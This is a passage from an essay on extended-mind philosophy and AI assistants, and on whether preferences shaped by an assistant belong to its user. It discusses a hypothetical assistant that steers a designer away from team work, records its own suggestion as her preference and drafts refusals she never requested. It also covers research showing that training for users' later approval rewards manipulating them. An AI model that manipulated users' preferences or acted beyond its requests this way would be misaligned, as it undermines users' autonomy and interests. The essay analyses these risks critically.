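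A notebook also can't predict Otto, and it doesn't change its entries to suit him. These differences alone needn't disqualify an assistant. People's brains predict what they will need, and their memories change over the years, often in flattering ways, without ceasing to be theirs. Otto also opens his own notebook, whereas an assistant's software often decides when to retrieve a memory. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) raise this issue in *ChatGPT, extended*, about a chatbot they built to answer questions using 58 of Clark's publications. They concluded that the passages it consulted didn't extend the language model itself, partly because a separate program fetched them. But control over retrieval matters less than it might seem. It can't be essential to human memory, because many of Inga's memories come to her without her looking for them.

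Changes that suit the maker are harder to reconcile with the idea that a system is part of you. The publisher of Otto's notebook might, for example, rewrite the directions overnight to send him past a shop that paid for the detour. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* reports that the philosopher Kim Sterelny thought the risk of sabotage was a reason not to count the notebook as part of Otto's mind, though he later softened this view. Clark and Chalmers point out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too. That answers the worry that someone might tamper with the notebook, but not the worry that its publisher revises it as part of its business.

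Clark and Chalmers don't say whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had inserted in his notebook. He wouldn't if he must have accepted an entry in the past for it to count as his belief. If that isn't required, whoever inserted the entry has put a belief in his mind. So even if something counts as part of a person's mind, it may not work in that person's interest.

*Shifting boundaries, extended minds* also describes research that treats trust between people and machines as mutual predictability. Otto can predict what his notebook will do, but it can't predict him. A user may have the reverse relationship with an assistant that predicts her well but behaves in ways she doesn't expect after every update. *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) proposes maintainability as a further condition for cases that involve AI. In the ordinary sense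 of the word, Otto can maintain his notebook by copying it into a new one when it wears out, but a user can't maintain a model after its developer withdraws it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users.

A person could also become part of the system that models them. Clark holds that the brain remains the core of an extended mind and its most active part. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* questions whether this must be true, and considers machines whose processing extends into people. A recommender that shows someone two videos to test which one they click uses that person's taste much as a thermostat uses a thermometer.

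### Consulted tools, extenders and parts of the self

Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". They note that Otto doesn't check his notebook, whereas a careful user checks a chatbot's answers because some are wrong. The careful user therefore doesn't meet Clark and Chalmers' condition of automatic trust, and anyone who does meet it is using the chatbot badly.

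The argument is most convincing for questions that chatbots often get wrong. Clark required only that people not *usually* scrutinise the information. People sometimes doubt their own memories, as when they go back to check that they locked the door. Someone might check a chatbot's legal advice but have good reason to trust its spelling. The answer may therefore differ between tasks and change as systems become more reliable.

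Margondai and colleagues prefer to call such systems "AI extenders", a term that José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019. An AI extender adds to a person's mental abilities, and the person need not trust it automatically. Because it adapts and has abilities of its own, it can also weaken the person's skills, make the person dependent on it or give someone else a means of manipulating them. The term describes a chatbot well, but without the condition of trust it is harder to explain why a chatbot extends a person's mind while a knowledgeable colleague only helps the person think.

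Clark returned to the subject in a 2025 article on generative AI, arguing that people have always thought with the help of tools and that chatbots continue this history. But he stressed that people need to learn what to trust and when. One of his examples was the board game Go, in which people's moves became more original after programs began to beat the best human players, and not only because people copied the programs. People can follow his advice to be selective and still trust a tool automatically, if the trust comes after long experience. For example, a driver may learn to follow a navigation system without question in town and to ignore it on mountain roads.

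Gutoreva and colleagues go furthest, since they want developers to model AI as part of the self. They regard the self as a model that the brain constructs and that the systems a person interacts with can reshape. They argue that users take preferences and ways of reasoning from AI into their picture of who they are. A personal assistant that included a digital twin would model the user and change the user at the same time.

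But something can reshape a person's self-image and remain outside the person. A man may take his politics and sense of humour from his father without his father becoming part of him. Gutoreva and colleagues also rely on the boundary they want to redraw. They want people to keep responsibility for goals and values, warn against handing authority to a machine without reflection, and say people may need to actively preserve their cognitive boundaries. This is sensible advice for someone working with a separate system. They could reply that people also have to supervise parts of themselves, such as a quick temper, but the system differs from those parts because a developer can update it.

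Clark and Chalmers thought that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. A company that deleted an assistant's memory might then be injuring the user, not just ending a service. But people can be strongly protected without assuming that their tools are part of them, since breaking a blind man's stick is a serious wrong whether or not the stick is part of him.

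### When a preference is the person's own

The preferences a user develops through using an assistant are part of her mind, even if the assistant is not. Take the earlier case of a chatbot that suggests working alone and later stores the idea as the user's own preference. Suppose the user is a designer who told the chatbot in January that she hoped to lead a team one day. It suggested working alone after she had a bad week with her colleagues, and it stored the preference once she had tried a few days at home and enjoyed them. For six months, it proposes solo projects and drafts polite refusals to join group ones. In July, her manager offers her a team. She turns the offer down and explains that she has always worked best alone. She has forgotten, as people often do, that a chatbot suggested the idea.

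One test is whether the preference matches what she wanted before. Hers fails, because in January she wanted to lead a team. But a change of mind that came from a wise mentor or a year of experience would fail too. A preference produced by harmful influence could also pass, as hers would have if the assistant had repeated her January ambition back to her until she stopped considering anything else. The result also depends on which earlier date is used for comparison, because at nineteen she may have dreamed of being a solitary illustrator.

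A second test is whether she endorses the preference on reflection. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's influential 1971 version, people identify with a desire when they want it to move them to act. The designer thinks it over in July and is glad to be someone who works alone, so she passes. This test leaves room for people to change. Its weakness is that her reflection relies on her memories, which include many pleasant days alone and almost no group projects, because the assistant helped her refuse them. If she talks it over with the assistant, its replies will also draw on the stored entry.

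A third test is whether she would endorse the process that formed the preference. In 1991, John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own only if they would not have resisted its development had they attended to it. If the designer read the full log, she would discover that the suggestion followed a single bad week, and that the entry about her recorded the assistant's idea after she had tried it for a few days. She might decide that the suggestion had given her a useful push, or she might be angry that a guess had limited what she did that year.

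The third test is the most informative because it gives her facts she lacked when she made her choice. It is still imperfect, since people can come to love things through processes they would have resisted, as when a boy who hates his compulsory piano lessons becomes a devoted musician. Her standards may also have changed, and after six months of praise for her focus, she may consider the automatic refusals considerate. She could check her conclusion by joining a group project for a month without the assistant, which would give her the experience she lacked when she reflected.

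### When the system can influence the endorsement

In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues examined what it means for an AI system to serve someone whose preferences it can influence. Common training methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. If those preferences can change, the developer has to decide whether to judge the result by the person's preferences before, during or after the influence.

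The designer's case shows why this choice matters. The numbers are invented ratings out of 10 for her year at work.

| What happens | Rating by her January preferences | Rating by her preferences at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Team projects, without steering | 6 | 6 |
| Solo work, after steering | 3 | 9 |

A system trained to get the highest rating from her at the end of the year would steer her towards working alone, because she would then give a 9 instead of a 6. Her rating would be sincere and she would pass the test of reflection, but the training would have produced her endorsement as well as her preference.

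Judging by her January preferences removes the incentive to steer her, because 3 is less than 6. But like the penalties on recommenders, it also counts against changes that she would later welcome. Carroll and colleagues also considered a stricter rule, which requires an action to be at least as good as leaving the person alone according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. This would forbid the steering, but it might also forbid harmless help that is slightly worse according to just one of those sets. Every objective they examined either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious.

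Training for approval also makes endorsement weaker evidence that a person would have formed a preference without the system. Suppose people endorse 90% of the preferences they would have formed anyway, and 30% of those they have only because of the system. Learning that someone endorses a preference then triples the odds that they would have formed it anyway. If the developer repeatedly tests versions of the system and keeps the one whose users are happiest with their new preferences, the 30% may rise towards 90%. If it reaches 90%, endorsement is no longer evidence of where a preference came from.

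Outsiders could misuse this argument to dismiss anything a user says in favour of an assistant. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that institutions already presume that people who have close relationships with chatbots are mistaken. A user who disagrees then seems to confirm that presumption. They want anyone who overrides a person's account of their own experience to give sufficient grounds and remain open to correction. In the designer's case, the fact that assistants can influence people would not be enough to override her account. A log of refusals that the assistant drafted without being asked would be relevant, and she should be the first to see it.

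### Close partners who shape each other

Influence over someone's preferences is not always suspect. Couples change each other for decades, and many are glad of it. In 1999, the psychologists Stephen Drigotas, Caryl Rusbult and colleagues described the "Michelangelo phenomenon", named after the sculptor's idea that carving releases a figure hidden in the stone. A person sees their partner as close to who the partner would like to be, and acts in ways that bring out those qualities. For example, a shy man wants to be better company, and his wife asks him to tell their guests about a disastrous camping trip. The guests laugh, and he tells another story the next time.

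Across four studies, people who felt that their partner affirmed them in this way also tended to move closer to their ideal selves and to have better relationships. These were associations, so people in happy relationships may just have given their partners more credit. Rusbult and others contrasted this process with a "Pygmalion phenomenon", in which someone tries to mold a partner to their own ideal rather than the partner's. An assistant that remembered the designer's ambition and found her a small group to lead would affirm her ideal, whereas the one in the example replaced it.

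Clark and Chalmers thought that, in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might play the role of Otto's notebook for the other. This comparison partly supports counting an assistant as part of its user, since an assistant can also offer reliable help and earn trust. But it is harder to see what an assistant is doing. The shy man knows what his wife hopes for, can tell when she is disappointed, and has friends who know them both, while the designer can't tell which stored entry led to a suggestion.

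A spouse also shapes only one person, whereas a single model can influence a large part of the population in the same direction. If an assistant with 700 million weekly users tipped one in a thousand of them towards working alone, that would be 700,000 people, each of whom would see only a personal decision. *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (Teixeira, Shergill and Laban, 2026) argues that habits people form with chatbots spread through their dealings with others. A chatbot could therefore influence people who never use one.

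A company can try a thousand versions of an assistant's remark on different users and keep whichever works best. Human partners also have their own interests, and some are skilled manipulators, but they can't test remarks on this scale. The company might judge the versions by users' progress towards their goals, renewed subscriptions or hours of use. Selecting for hours of use could favour an assistant that encourages the designer to work alone, if people without colleagues nearby ask it more questions. To check for this bias, the company could randomly assign users with similar ambitions to assistants selected by different measures, and count how often each assistant recommends working alone.
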